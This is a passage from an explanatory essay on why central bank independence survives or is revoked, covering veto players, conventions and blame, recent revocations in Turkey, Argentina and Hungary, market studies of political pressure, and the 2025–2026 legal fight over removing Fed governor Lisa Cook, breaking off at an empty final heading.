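Still, countries with many veto players differ from others in many ways. They often have stronger courts and a freer press, and either could restrain a government that wanted to dismiss a central banker. Keefer and Stasavage's result about political distance is harder to explain by good institutions in general, because courts do not obviously work better when the parties in government disagree more.

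### The German states as guardians

West Germany shows how veto players protect a central bank. According to Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, changing the Bundesbank law required the consent of the second chamber of parliament, which the regional state governments controlled. The states also appointed most of the bank's governing council.

In Lohmann's account, the state governments were "quite inattentive when it comes to inflation", but they reacted strongly whenever the central government proposed to reorganise the bank, because they wanted to keep their appointments. So some of the Bundesbank's most effective defenders cared little about the purpose of its independence. That made them dependable, because a recession would not change their minds as it might have changed the minds of people who believed in low inflation.

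Berger and de Haan (1997) reached a similar conclusion about the 1957 law. The Allies had made West Germany's central bank autonomous in 1948, and it kept that autonomy mainly because politicians could not agree on how much of the bank should belong to the states. Public opinion and political instability also mattered, but less.

The central government eventually got most of what it wanted in 1957, and again in 1992, when Germany had to fit the former East German states into the system. Both changes came late and hurt the government politically, but they did not disrupt the economy. Lohmann compares this with a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part that engineers design to break first under stress so that the rest of the machine survives.

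She also says that voters played no role in either of those debates. Hayo and Hefeker report that Adenauer, during his quarrel with the bank in 1956, threatened to change the central bank law and dropped the threat for fear of a public outcry. The two accounts seem to conflict but are compatible, because a chancellor's open attack on the central bank is front-page news, while few voters will follow an argument about who appoints council members. Lohmann herself thinks German voters acted as a referee in public conflicts and were ready to punish a government that let inflation run out of control.

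Checks and balances might even produce some of the restraint usually credited to conservative bankers. Lohmann (1998) argued that they can hinder pre-election booms on their own. If members of a bank's council owe their seats to rival parties in different regions, no single government can easily get them all to cut rates before its own election.

Britain and New Zealand do not fit this theory well. Mark Hallerberg's *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions* argues that parties prefer a dependent central bank in unitary countries where one party usually governs alone. Yet one-party governments in New Zealand in 1989 and Britain in 1997 gave their central banks control of interest rates. Veto players do not explain why these governments gave up that power, and they barely explain why later British governments have not taken it back.

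Gilardi (2007) found another puzzle when he compared central banks with other regulators in Western Europe. Governments are supposed to make both independent for much the same reasons, but the number of veto players was related to central bank independence and regulator independence in opposite directions. Perhaps governments with many veto players have less need of independent regulators because their policies are already hard to change. But then it is unclear why the same would not apply to monetary policy, unless monetary policy is a special case because interest rates are easy to change.

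### How a convention can bind

When a government has a secure majority and faces no veto players, a convention may take the place of a legal obstacle. The example with two outcomes shows how this could work. When c is 2, a government loses by repealing the law as long as most people expect the law to stand, so it leaves the law alone, which confirms their expectation. The government does better by keeping the law even if its ministers consider the central bank a nuisance and do not believe that independence is good.

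So far the example has treated c as a given number, but in practice part of it depends on what people expect of each other. A member of parliament is more willing to rebel over an attack on the central bank if others seem likely to join in. Investors sell government bonds partly because they expect other investors to sell. If everyone assumed that nobody else would object, c would be low, however much each of them disliked repeal in private.

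Rogoff had doubted that millions of wage bargainers could settle on a common response to a broken promise. Lohmann answers that creating an institution gives them something to coordinate on. She compares a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say their vows in church before their relatives. The couple in the restaurant can much more easily disagree later about what they promised. Similarly, a minister can reinterpret a vague promise of low inflation, but everyone can see that a minister who dismisses a central banker for refusing orders has broken the commitment to independence.

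Lohmann calls the political damage a government suffers for defying the central bank an audience cost, and she thinks the amount of damage depends on who is watching. Voters can throw a government out, but they notice only a few conspicuous events and will not listen to technical excuses. Bankers, unions and academic economists follow the details and can tell a good excuse from a bad one, but there are too few of them to swing an election. The Bundesbank announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Its reputation did not suffer, because it explained its reasons to experts who understood them.

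On this account, a convention should protect a central bank best against open repeal or the dismissal of its governor, and less well against pressure that outsiders cannot see, such as Nixon's on Burns. A government that wants lower interest rates therefore has a reason to put private pressure on the bank's leaders instead of changing the law.

The political scientist Kathleen McNamara, in *Rational Fictions* (2002), explained the convention differently. She doubted that the evidence on inflation was strong enough to explain why so many governments with different economies had adopted independent central banks within a few years of each other. In her view, independence had become what sociologists call a norm, a shared standard among investors, international organisations and other governments for what a properly run state looks like. Governments copied it to gain legitimacy, much as companies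 adopt the management practices of respected competitors. McNamara also stressed that independence has winners and losers, and that describing monetary policy as technical hides this.

McNamara's account explains why independence spread to countries where it did little to reduce inflation. It also suggests that the laws could survive disappointing results, because governments might go on treating independence as respectable for years. In the model of two outcomes, by contrast, people keep trusting the law only because the bank delivers the zero inflation they expect, so a long run of high inflation should make wage bargainers doubt the arrangement fairly soon.

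Explanations of this kind are hard to refute because they can attribute a law's survival to people's belief in it and its repeal to the loss of that belief. The model at least predicts that support for a law can collapse suddenly after a seemingly minor change in expectations, whereas a theory based on veto players predicts that repeal follows a change in who holds power. Either prediction could fail in a particular case, but testing one against the other would require a measure of whether people expected repeal before it happened. Surveys of expected inflation are only a rough substitute.

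### A central bank to blame

Most of these explanations assume that a legislature would like to control interest rates but is deterred from doing so. The political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel questioned that assumption for the United States in *The Myth of Independence* (2017), arguing that members of Congress benefit from not running the Federal Reserve. Members can blame the Fed when the economy does badly and tell voters who complain about mortgage rates that Congress did not set them.

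Binder and Spindel describe a cycle of blame and reform. When unemployment rises, lawmakers pay more attention to the Fed and introduce more bills to change it, but few of the bills pass. After a severe crisis, Congress does amend the Federal Reserve Act, but it tends to give the Fed more power along with more supervision. In 1935, after the banking collapse, it strengthened the Board in Washington. In 1977, after years of high inflation and unemployment, it wrote goals into the Act and required the Senate to confirm the chairman.

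The financial crisis of 2008 led to another round of proposals to limit the Fed's independence. In March 2010, McCallum argued against proposals to have politicians appoint the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, to take away those presidents' votes on interest rates, or to have an appointed board audit the Fed's policy decisions. A bill that Senator Christopher Dodd introduced that month would have let the US president choose the head of the New York Reserve Bank, but Congress dropped this provision from the final law. The law limited the Fed's emergency lending and ordered an audit of the loans it made during the crisis, but it also gave the Fed new responsibility for supervising large financial companies and left its control of interest rates unchanged.

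In the model's terms, losing someone to blame is part of the revocation cost. A Congress that took over interest rates could cut them before an election but would also have to answer for every increase. This could explain why members often attack the Fed but seldom legislate against it. A speech or a doomed bill lets them side with angry borrowers without taking over rate decisions.

If Binder and Spindel are right, the Fed is independent roughly to the extent that Congress wants to avoid responsibility for its decisions. Its independence is therefore more secure for unpopular interest rate decisions than for rescues of particular banks, where members may see more to gain from intervening. It also depends on voters believing that the Fed makes its own decisions, so members who want to keep blaming it cannot instruct it too openly.

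The Fed has its own reason to stay within those limits, as its fear of Congress in the 1940s showed. Binder and Spindel likewise argue that the Fed escaped the Treasury's control in the Accord of 1951 with help from members of Congress, notably Senator Paul Douglas, and came to depend more on Congress as a result. The long survival of the Federal Reserve Act, like the unused override clauses in Britain and New Zealand, cannot by itself show how often a central bank set the rate it thought best.

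Politicians' desire for someone to blame protects a central bank's independence less reliably than a veto player does. Politicians who expect interest rates to be unpopular whoever sets them benefit from being able to blame the bank. Those who are confident that lower rates would be popular, and that the inflation would arrive after the next election, have little use for a scapegoat and more reason to want control.

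## Governments that took independence back, 2010–2024

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted low interest rates, partly because he believed that high rates cause inflation, so having a central bank to blame for high rates was of little use to him. From 2018 he took control of the central bank, and Turkey became the clearest recent example of a government that revoked independence and suffered badly for it. Other governments took back some control in these years in other ways, usually with less harm.

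| Country | What the government did | Who else had to agree | First financial reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2018–2021 | Dismissed governors by decree | Nobody | Small at first; the lira lost more than half its value once rates were cut |
| Argentina, 2010–2012 | Removed the governor, then rewrote the charter | Congress, for the charter | Muted by currency controls |
| Hungary, 2010–2013 | Rewrote the law and filled vacancies with allies | Nobody at home | Record low for the forint |
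| Japan, 2012–2013 | Threatened to amend the law | The central bank, which gave way | Weaker yen, higher share prices |
| New Zealand, 2018 and 2023 | Changed the bank's goal and changed it back | Parliament | None visible |

### Turkey

On paper, Turkey's central bank was well protected. It averaged 0.9 out of 1 on Garriga's legal index after 2010, which put it around the 90th percentile, according to Carola Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*. (She is an economist, and a different person from Sarah Binder, the co-author of *The Myth of Independence*.)

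Turkey's central bank had stopped acting independently in practice years before the law changed. To slow inflation, a central bank has to raise its interest rate by more than inflation has risen, because otherwise borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee (2022), in *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy*, estimate that the Turkish bank met this condition after the 2001 crisis but stopped doing so around 2010. To avoid angering the government, it kept its announced rate low and lent to commercial banks at other, less conspicuous rates. By September 2021 a dollar cost about five times as many lira as in 2003, while the dollar had risen only about 30 percent against other emerging-market currencies.

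In July 2018, as Turkey moved to an executive presidency, the government deleted the central bank governor's five-year term from the law. It used a power Parliament had given the cabinet to issue decree-laws adapting existing statutes to the amended constitution (Constitutional Court of Turkey, *Press Release concerning the Decision Annulling Certain Provisions of Decree-Law no. 703*, 2024). A former central banker called the term a "shield" against politicians (Free Malaysia Today, *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor*, 2018). Under a further decree, the president would appoint the governor for four years (Hürriyet Daily News, *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period*).

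Investors barely reacted to Turkey's decrees. After one of them, the lira was down 0.2 percent for the day, Ant reported in *Turkey Strips Government of Role in Naming Central Bank Chief*. It had fallen much more in May, when Erdoğan said he meant to take more control of monetary policy, and the central bank had to raise rates to stop the slide. By July, investors may already have expected most of what the decrees did.

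On 6 July 2019 Erdoğan removed Turkey's central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, by decree. The decree cited two legal provisions, according to the Turkish news site Bianet, but Erdoğan told his party's lawmakers that Çetinkaya had refused the government's repeated demands to cut rates, according to Kyiv Post's *Erdogan says Turkish central bank chief ousted for refusing rate cuts*. González-Páramo recounts that Erdoğan fired the bank's chief economist and other senior officials that August, then two more governors, one in 2020 and one in March 2021, after they raised rates. Still, inflation was just under 10 percent in September 2019, so for a while Erdoğan could believe that the dismissals had done no harm.

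The governor whom President Erdoğan of Turkey appointed in March 2021 was a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had written newspaper columns arguing that high rates cause inflation, but the bank did not cut rates until September. In August its rate-setting committee left the rate unchanged and promised to keep it above inflation, and the lira gained about 4 percent over the following weeks. The committee then cut the rate by one percentage point in September, when inflation was above 19 percent against a target of 5 percent. Erdoğan dismissed two deputy governors in mid-October, and the committee cut the rate by two points later that month and by one point each in November and December.

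By 20 December the price of a dollar had more than doubled. Gürkaynak and colleagues point out that the yield on five-year government bonds and the interest rate on consumer loans rose while the central bank was cutting. Lenders had concluded that the bank no longer meant to restrain inflation, so they demanded higher rates to compensate. The government could set the overnight rate, but households and the Treasury mostly borrow for longer, so their borrowing costs rose.

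That day the government promised that if the lira fell by more than lira deposits earned, the Treasury would pay savers the difference. This calmed the market by moving the risk to taxpayers. Inflation reached 36 percent at the end of 2021 and 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere in 2022, which explains some of the inflation but not why it was so much higher in Turkey than in its peers. Public debt was low, so the government did not need to print money to cover its deficit, which is the usual cause of such episodes.

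Voters did not impose the penalty that, according to several theories, makes revoking independence risky for a government. Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 with inflation still near 40 percent, although much else was at stake. He changed course only after the election. A new governor took over in June, and by March 2024 the bank had raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 percent.

The courts acted too slowly to deter a president who wanted lower rates within months. In June 2024, nearly six years after the 2018 decree-law, Turkey's Constitutional Court published a ruling that annulled parts of it, including the president's power to dismiss central bank governors, and gave parliament twelve months to legislate. The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder counted five governors fired in the previous five years. The justice minister responded that the president's appointment powers were unaffected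 because they also came from the constitution and other decrees, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*.

### Argentina and Hungary

Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, wanted the central bank's foreign reserves more than lower interest rates. In January 2010 the governor, Martín Redrado, refused to hand over reserves to pay government debt. The president dismissed him by emergency decree without first consulting Congress, which the bank's charter required. A judge reinstated him the next day, but he resigned about three weeks later, before the end of the month.

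His successor, Mercedes Marcó del Pont, was more cooperative, and the government went on drawing on the reserves. It had been doing so for two years when Congress changed the bank's charter in 2012. According to Binder, the new charter replaced the single goal of price stability with three: stable prices, financial stability and "growth with social fairness". It also dropped the rule that reserves must back the currency. The bank's board would now decide how much it needed to keep, and the government could borrow the rest.

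The economic damage from Argentina's decision to take back central bank independence is hard to measure with the usual indicators. Few economists believed the official inflation figures after 2007, and from late 2011 the government restricted purchases of dollars, so the official exchange rate could not show how many people wanted to sell their pesos. The country had also had little access to foreign lenders since its 2001 default, so it could not lose much foreign lending.

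Hungary was more exposed to outside pressure. Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution, and soon cut the central bank governor's salary by about three quarters. It also gave parliament the power to choose the outside members of the council that sets interest rates. At the end of 2011 it passed a law allowing the government to appoint an additional deputy governor and enlarge the council. But Hungary was seeking a loan from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had broken off talks over the bill. In early January 2012 the forint fell to a record low against the euro and the yield on ten-year government bonds rose above 10 percent. The European Commission then opened legal proceedings, because the EU treaties protect the independence of central banks even in member states outside the euro.

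The government amended the law that summer, so an outside body that could withhold money had in effect acted as a veto player, but it had no say over who filled vacancies. In August 2012 the council's outside members, whom the governing majority had picked the year before, outvoted the governor and his deputies and began cutting rates. When the governor's term ended in March 2013, Orbán replaced him with his own economy minister, and a law later that year also put the bank in charge of financial regulation. The bank's main rate fell from 7 percent to 2.1 percent by mid-2014. Inflation also fell, to around zero, as it did across much of Europe, so nobody can show that the appointments harmed price stability in those years.

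Hungary's government could change the majority on the central bank's council without passing a new law, so veto players of the kind Keefer and Stasavage studied could not protect the bank's independence.

### Threats in Japan and Britain

*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models conflicts between governments and central banks as a form of crisis bargaining. The model predicts that populist politicians will often force a nominally independent bank to obey them without changing its legal status, though the best example involves a fairly conventional politician.

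By 2012, prices in Japan had been roughly stable or falling for well over a decade, and politicians wanted the Bank of Japan to do more about it. In July the bank was still resisting pressure to expand its bond purchases. During that autumn's election campaign Shinzo Abe, the opposition leader, demanded a 2 percent inflation target and said he would consider amending the 1997 law that made the bank independent. In December his coalition won more than two thirds of the lower house, enough to override the upper house, and he repeated the threat.

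On 22 January 2013 the Japanese government and the Bank of Japan issued a joint statement in which the bank adopted a 2 percent inflation target, with two of the nine board members voting against. The governor, Masaaki Shirakawa, stepped down in March, three weeks early, and his successor began buying bonds on a far larger scale. As in Lohmann's model, the bank gave way and the government never had to use its power to override it. Because Abe did not change the central bank law, an index of legal independence would show no change.

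Abe's threat did him little harm because investors liked it. The yen fell from about 80 to the dollar in mid-November to about 90 by late January, and share prices rose. In Turkey, a falling currency was a sign that people expected too much inflation, whereas Abe struggled to persuade the Japanese to expect any. Even so, Japanese inflation did not settle above 2 percent until 2022.

A similar threat failed in Britain. According to González-Páramo, Liz Truss's programme in July 2022 included a review of the Bank of England's independence that might have allowed government guidance on interest rates. She dropped the idea in September, shortly after becoming prime minister. Her party had a majority in Parliament, but British inflation was around 10 percent, and any hint of easier money was more frightening than it had been in Tokyo.

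### Changing the goal in New Zealand

In 2018 New Zealand's coalition government, which included the populist New Zealand First party, gave the central bank an employment goal alongside stable prices, its only goal since 1989. It also moved decisions on interest rates from the governor to a committee that includes a Treasury representative. A new government removed the employment goal in December 2023. Parliament passed the 2018 and 2023 changes by ordinary majorities.

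Binder expected the 2018 change to lower New Zealand's score for the bank's objectives, as the 2012 charter had lowered Argentina's. The two changes have little else in common. Argentina's government also got access to the bank's reserves, while New Zealand's committee still set interest rates and aimed for inflation of about 2 percent. Debelle and Fischer proposed that elected politicians should choose a central bank's goals, and by that standard it is doubtful whether New Zealand's change was a revocation at all.

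In the Reserve Bank's quarterly survey, expected inflation two years ahead stayed close to 2 percent through 2018 and 2019. It fell from about 2.8 percent in late 2023 to about 2 percent by August 2024, after the employment goal was removed, but the likelier reason is that actual inflation was falling fast over the same months.

### How common pressure is

Few governments have openly repealed central bank independence, even in recent years. Since 2016, 35 reforms have increased legal independence and 7 have reduced it, according to Romelli's figures, cited by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. Political pressure without a change in the law is far more common. Binder (2019), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, measured it using the country reports that two business-research firms publish on most of the world. She searched them for phrases such as "political interference",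 read more than 500 relevant reports, and recorded whether each of 118 central banks faced pressure in each quarter since 2010 and, if so, whether it resisted or gave in.

About 39 percent of the central banks faced political pressure at least once before late 2019. In an average quarter 6 percent of them did, with a peak of 14 percent in early 2019. The pressure was for easier policy in about 91 percent of the reports, and changing the law came up in only 4 percent. Banks with strong legal protection came under pressure about as often as the rest. Turkey's central bank was under pressure in 60 percent of quarters. Nationalist governments were especially likely to apply pressure, and governments facing strong checks and balances were less likely to.

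Binder also found that inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank resisted. She suggests that people start to doubt the bank before it has done anything wrong. That would fit the models in which suspicion of repeal is enough to raise inflation expectations, but the coding allows other explanations. "Resisting" includes cases where an analyst only thought pressure might come, such as a 2014 report on Angola about what could happen if growth slipped. A bank that cuts rates for its own reasons while ministers are demanding a cut looks as if it has succumbed. A government short of money may also pressure its central bank while causing inflation in other ways.

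### What futures traders made of the tweets

The United States offers a cleaner test of whether public pressure alone changes expectations. During his first term, President Donald Trump attacked the Federal Reserve on Twitter, where each message is time-stamped to the second. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) compared these times with trades in futures contracts that pay according to the average overnight interest rate in a later month, so their prices reflect the rate traders expect. If traders thought the Fed was immune to pressure, a tweet demanding lower rates should not move those prices.

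The three economists selected tweets that called for easier policy, dropped those that coincided with other relevant news, and measured the change in expected rates from just before each tweet to five minutes after it. These fell by an average of 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), equivalent to a one-percentage-point rise in the probability of a quarter-point cut. The fall was 0.64 basis points for contracts that ran past eleven or twelve of the Fed's meetings. Contracts that expired before the next scheduled meeting did not move, so a quirk of trading is unlikely to explain the effect.

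Over a full day the average fall was 2.15 basis points. Adding up the daily effects of all the tweets gives 64 basis points for the shorter contracts and 115 for the longest. By comparison, the Fed had raised rates by 225 basis points between 2015 and 2018. These totals are much less reliable than the five-minute estimates, because other news can affect a full day's change and the sum assumes that no tweet's effect wore off.

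Bianchi and colleagues also estimate that actual interest rates fell in the months after the tweets, while output and share prices rose. They take this as evidence that the tweets did not simply reveal bad economic news. But the trade disputes of 2018 and 2019 gave Trump a reason to criticize the Fed and also gave the Fed a reason to cut rates, and monthly data can hardly separate the effect of the tweets from that of the disputes.

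*Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) uses Reuters reports of public pressure on the Fed from politicians of all kinds between 1988 and 2025. It finds that expected interest rates fall by about one basis point per episode, and that the effect is larger outside Trump's presidencies. The effect disappears for rates more than three months ahead, whereas in the tweet study it grows with the horizon. Both studies find that traders expect pressure to work a little. The reaction is also stronger when the Fed's Board is politically aligned with the administration, which suggests that traders pay attention to who holds the seats.

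Yields on long-term Treasury bonds fell after Trump's tweets criticizing the Fed, while Turkish long-term yields rose as the central bank gave in to political pressure. American investors apparently expected the Fed to ease policy slightly but still control inflation. As long as they believe that, a president can lower borrowing costs by complaining in public, without giving anything up.

### When revocation is expensive

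The text of a central bank law was easier to defend than the people who apply it. Hungary's creditors got a statute amended but could do nothing about appointments. In Turkey and Argentina, the formal safeguards either delayed a president by a few weeks or led to an objection only years later. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence*, however, finds that the rise of populism within a country is associated with weaker legal protection but not with more dismissals of governors. This may be because many governments can wait for a governor's term to end, as Orbán did.

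Openness about breaching independence mattered less than Lohmann's audience costs would suggest. Erdoğan told his own lawmakers why he had dismissed the central bank governor in 2019, but the worst damage came more than two years later, when the bank cut rates with inflation near 20 percent. Investors seem to have reacted more to the policy than to the breach. They could react quickly because they were free to sell lira, whereas Argentine savers faced currency controls and Hungary's bondholders had the most influence while the government needed a loan.

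In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. They read news reports on every case that did not follow routine procedure and classed 50 of the changes as politically motivated. Countries' legal independence scores bore almost no relation to how often politically motivated changes happened. After one was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and economic growth increased at least temporarily. The government therefore got some of what it wanted, as the models of surprise inflation predict.

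The lasting damage depended on the successor. Over two years, expected long-term inflation rose about one percentage point more than in comparable countries when the new governor favoured unconventional policies, but it did not rise when the new governor was orthodox. Hindsight may explain some of this difference, because Bolhuis and colleagues judged governors' orthodoxy on their whole term, including what they did once inflation was already high. They also count the 2015 removal of Argentina's governor as political, though the incoming president thought him unqualified, so the category includes governments that may have wanted a sounder bank. But if the result is roughly right, a government can force out a governor, appoint an orthodox replacement and have lower interest rates for a time without much lasting loss of trust.

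## The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, 2025–2026

In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before. Trump wanted lower interest rates, and Cook's term ran until 2038. The Federal Reserve Act let him remove her only "for cause", so he needed a reason that would stand up in court.

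### The letter to Lisa Cook

On 20 August William Pulte, who headed the federal agency that oversees housing finance, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump used social media to call for her resignation. On 25 August he wrote to her that he had "reason to believe" she might have made false statements and that he was removing her. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors had not charged her by mid-October 2026.

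Cook sued, and on 9 September a district judge issued a preliminary injunction that kept her in office while the case continued. The judge held that the Act did not let a president remove a governor solely for conduct before taking office, and that Trump should have given Cook a hearing first. Six days later, an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction. The Supreme Court put off its own decision until it had heard the case, so Cook could keep voting on interest rates.

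The judge ruled within fifteen days, soon enough to stop Trump from filling Cook's seat. Turkey's Constitutional Court had taken nearly six years. A court can protect only an official who is willing to stay and fight, as Cook was. Argentina's Martín Redrado had won reinstatement even faster but soon resigned.

### Powell, the Senate and a new chairman

Early in 2026 the Justice Department tried to investigate the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, over his brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the department's subpoenas, and it later dropped the case, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026).

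The inquiry made it harder for Trump to replace Powell. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate banking committee, said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed until the department had resolved the matter. Republicans had a majority of only two on the committee, so without his vote they could at best tie. He was not running for re-election, so his party had little leverage over him. Trump's nominee, the former Fed governor Kevin Warsh, became chairman in May, after the department had given up the inquiry. In Keefer and Stasavage's terms, Tillis was for a few months a veto player whose interests differed from the president's.

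Powell's term as chairman ended that month, but his separate term as a governor runs until January 2028. Chairmen usually leave the Board when they step down, but Powell decided to stay, as Marriner Eccles did after Truman declined to reappoint him as chairman in 1948. Trump had by then put three of the seven governors on the Board: Warsh, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman. If either Powell or Cook had left, Trump could have appointed a fourth and had a majority. The Board also approves the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, who hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates, so a majority could in time have influenced those votes too.

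### What the Supreme Court decided

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to suspend the order protecting Cook. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook*, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. He concluded that each of the government's main arguments would in effect have let the president dismiss governors at will.

The government argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause. Roberts replied that courts interpret statutes, including this one. Congress could have exempted these removals from judicial review but had not.

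The two sides also disagreed about what counts as cause. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, provided it was more than a policy disagreement. Cook wanted to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post. The Court rejected both definitions and called for a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A judge has to ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. The district judge had ruled that conduct before taking office cannot count, but the Court left that question open by rejecting Cook's definition.

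The government also said that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office during the lawsuit and could at most award back pay later. Roberts answered that this would let a president keep a governor out for a very long time without substantial cause.

Trump lost on a narrower ground. The Court had held since 1901 that an official with a fixed term and protection from removal must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Cook should at least have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of documents might have been enough, but a social media post telling her to resign was not.

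Roberts gave weight to the appearance of independence as well as to independence itself, and he quoted Hamilton's 1790 warning about suspicion. This helps explain why the threshold for dismissal has to be substantial. If almost any past misstep could get a governor dismissed, governors would know that when they voted. The public would know it too, and could suspect a governor of giving in to pressure even if she had not.

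The Court did not decide whether Trump may remove Cook. It had not seen the mortgage documents, and it declined to define "cause" fully. The Court added in a footnote that the injunction did not stop the president from trying again.

The four dissenters had different objections, which the Congressional Research Service summarises:

- Clarence Thomas thought "cause" was a weak protection and that the alleged fraud satisfied it. He would have left the constitutional question alone or held the protection invalid.
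- Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, would have suspended the injunction. He criticised the majority for settling complicated new questions before the lower courts had developed the facts.
- Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the scope of the case and deserved more than a few paragraphs.

Only Thomas argued that the Constitution might entitle the president to dismiss governors at will. The government had conceded that their protection against such dismissal was valid. The justices were therefore less divided over the Fed's independence than the vote suggests, although only five of them have committed themselves to upholding it.

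### Why other agencies lost the same protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter. The Court had upheld this protection in 1935, but it now ruled that presidents must generally be able to remove senior executive officials at will. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so those who exercise it on his behalf must answer to him.

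The Court left room for exceptions outside what it called "the heartland of executive power". It said the Federal Reserve might be one because people outside the executive branch had traditionally done its kind of work. In *Cook* the majority relied on the independence of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which is a slightly awkward precedent because both banks lost their charters.

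Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Fed supervises banks and enforces rules against them, much as other agencies do in their own fields. Roberts replied that the Fed could grow with the economy and still follow the principle behind the early banks, which was that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy. But according to a footnote, the ruling did not mean Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

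The commissioners lost their protection even though Congress never voted to repeal it. Judges, too, can therefore revoke an agency's independence, which would matter for the Fed if one of the five justices changed sides or left the Court.

Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five, wanted to settle the question at once. He wrote that after *Slaughter*, any doubt about the Fed's status could create confusion about whether the president could immediately remove several governors, and could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. The expected financial damage was one of his reasons to rule quickly, so investors may have helped protect the Fed without having to sell anything.

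### Warsh raises rates

Trump had long demanded lower rates (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). On 16 September 2026 the Fed's rate-setting committee instead voted 12–0 to raise them (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). The quarter-point increase, the first in three years, took the Fed's main rate to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. Inflation had been above the 2 percent target for five years.

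A new chairman suspected of wanting to please the president has a good reason to raise rates early. But in Backus and Driffill's model, a policymaker who intends to give way later would also raise them early, so one increase is weak evidence of which type Warsh is. He also had only one of the committee's twelve votes. If he had held out for a cut, his colleagues could have outvoted him, and a chairman who is outvoted soon loses authority. Outsiders cannot tell how far he led the committee rather than followed it.

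The committee left rates unchanged on 28 October, six days before the midterm elections. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, voted for another increase, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). Warsh argued that the earlier tightening was starting to work, though holding rates just before an election can look like a favour to the president. Inflation excluding food and energy then rose from 3.1 percent in September to 3.3 percent in October.

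On 6 December, three days before the committee's next decision, Trump called rates "FAR TOO HIGH". ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026) reports that he has called the other members "political" and "hostile" but has defended Warsh, who speaks to him often. Trump said Warsh had phoned to compliment the economy, then joked that Warsh would next say rates had to go up. Nixon and Burns also talked often, but the Fed loosened policy under Burns and has so far tightened it under Warsh.

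Warsh has also made the Fed harder for outsiders to monitor. He is reducing the number of votes on interest rates and disclosing less than his predecessors, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*. He may have sound reasons, since he has long argued that central bankers talk too much. But outsiders rely on votes and explanations to tell an honest judgement from a political favour. Fewer votes will mean fewer signals like the October dissents, which showed that two members thought policy was too loose just before an election.

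### A second attempt to dismiss Cook

On 9 October the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" into Cook and said that she "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its members are Trump's top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labour secretary. The committee will advise Trump on whether he has cause to dismiss her. President William Howard Taft once used a committee of the same name to decide whether he could dismiss two customs officials. Roberts had mentioned Taft's committee in *Cook* as an example of a more formal process than the law requires.

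Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased". He said she would be at meetings in Europe on 5 November and could not appear until after the Fed's December meeting. On 3 November officials warned that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) notes that the White House then moved the hearing to 14 December. On 17 November Lowell said she would not take part. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), he called the committee a façade for a decision already made and argued that she had a duty to the Fed not to take part in anything that would undermine its independence.

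Cook's refusal to attend is risky, because the Supreme Court said she must have an opportunity to respond, and a judge might decide that she had one and turned it down. But attending would lend credibility to a panel made up entirely of the president's appointees, and a judge might later treat the hearing as fair because she had taken part.

The right to a hearing has delayed Trump's attempt to remove Cook by more than a year, but a president who is willing to wait can satisfy it by holding one. If he dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether her mortgage papers meet the substantial threshold, and nobody yet knows how high that threshold is.

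### What investors made of it

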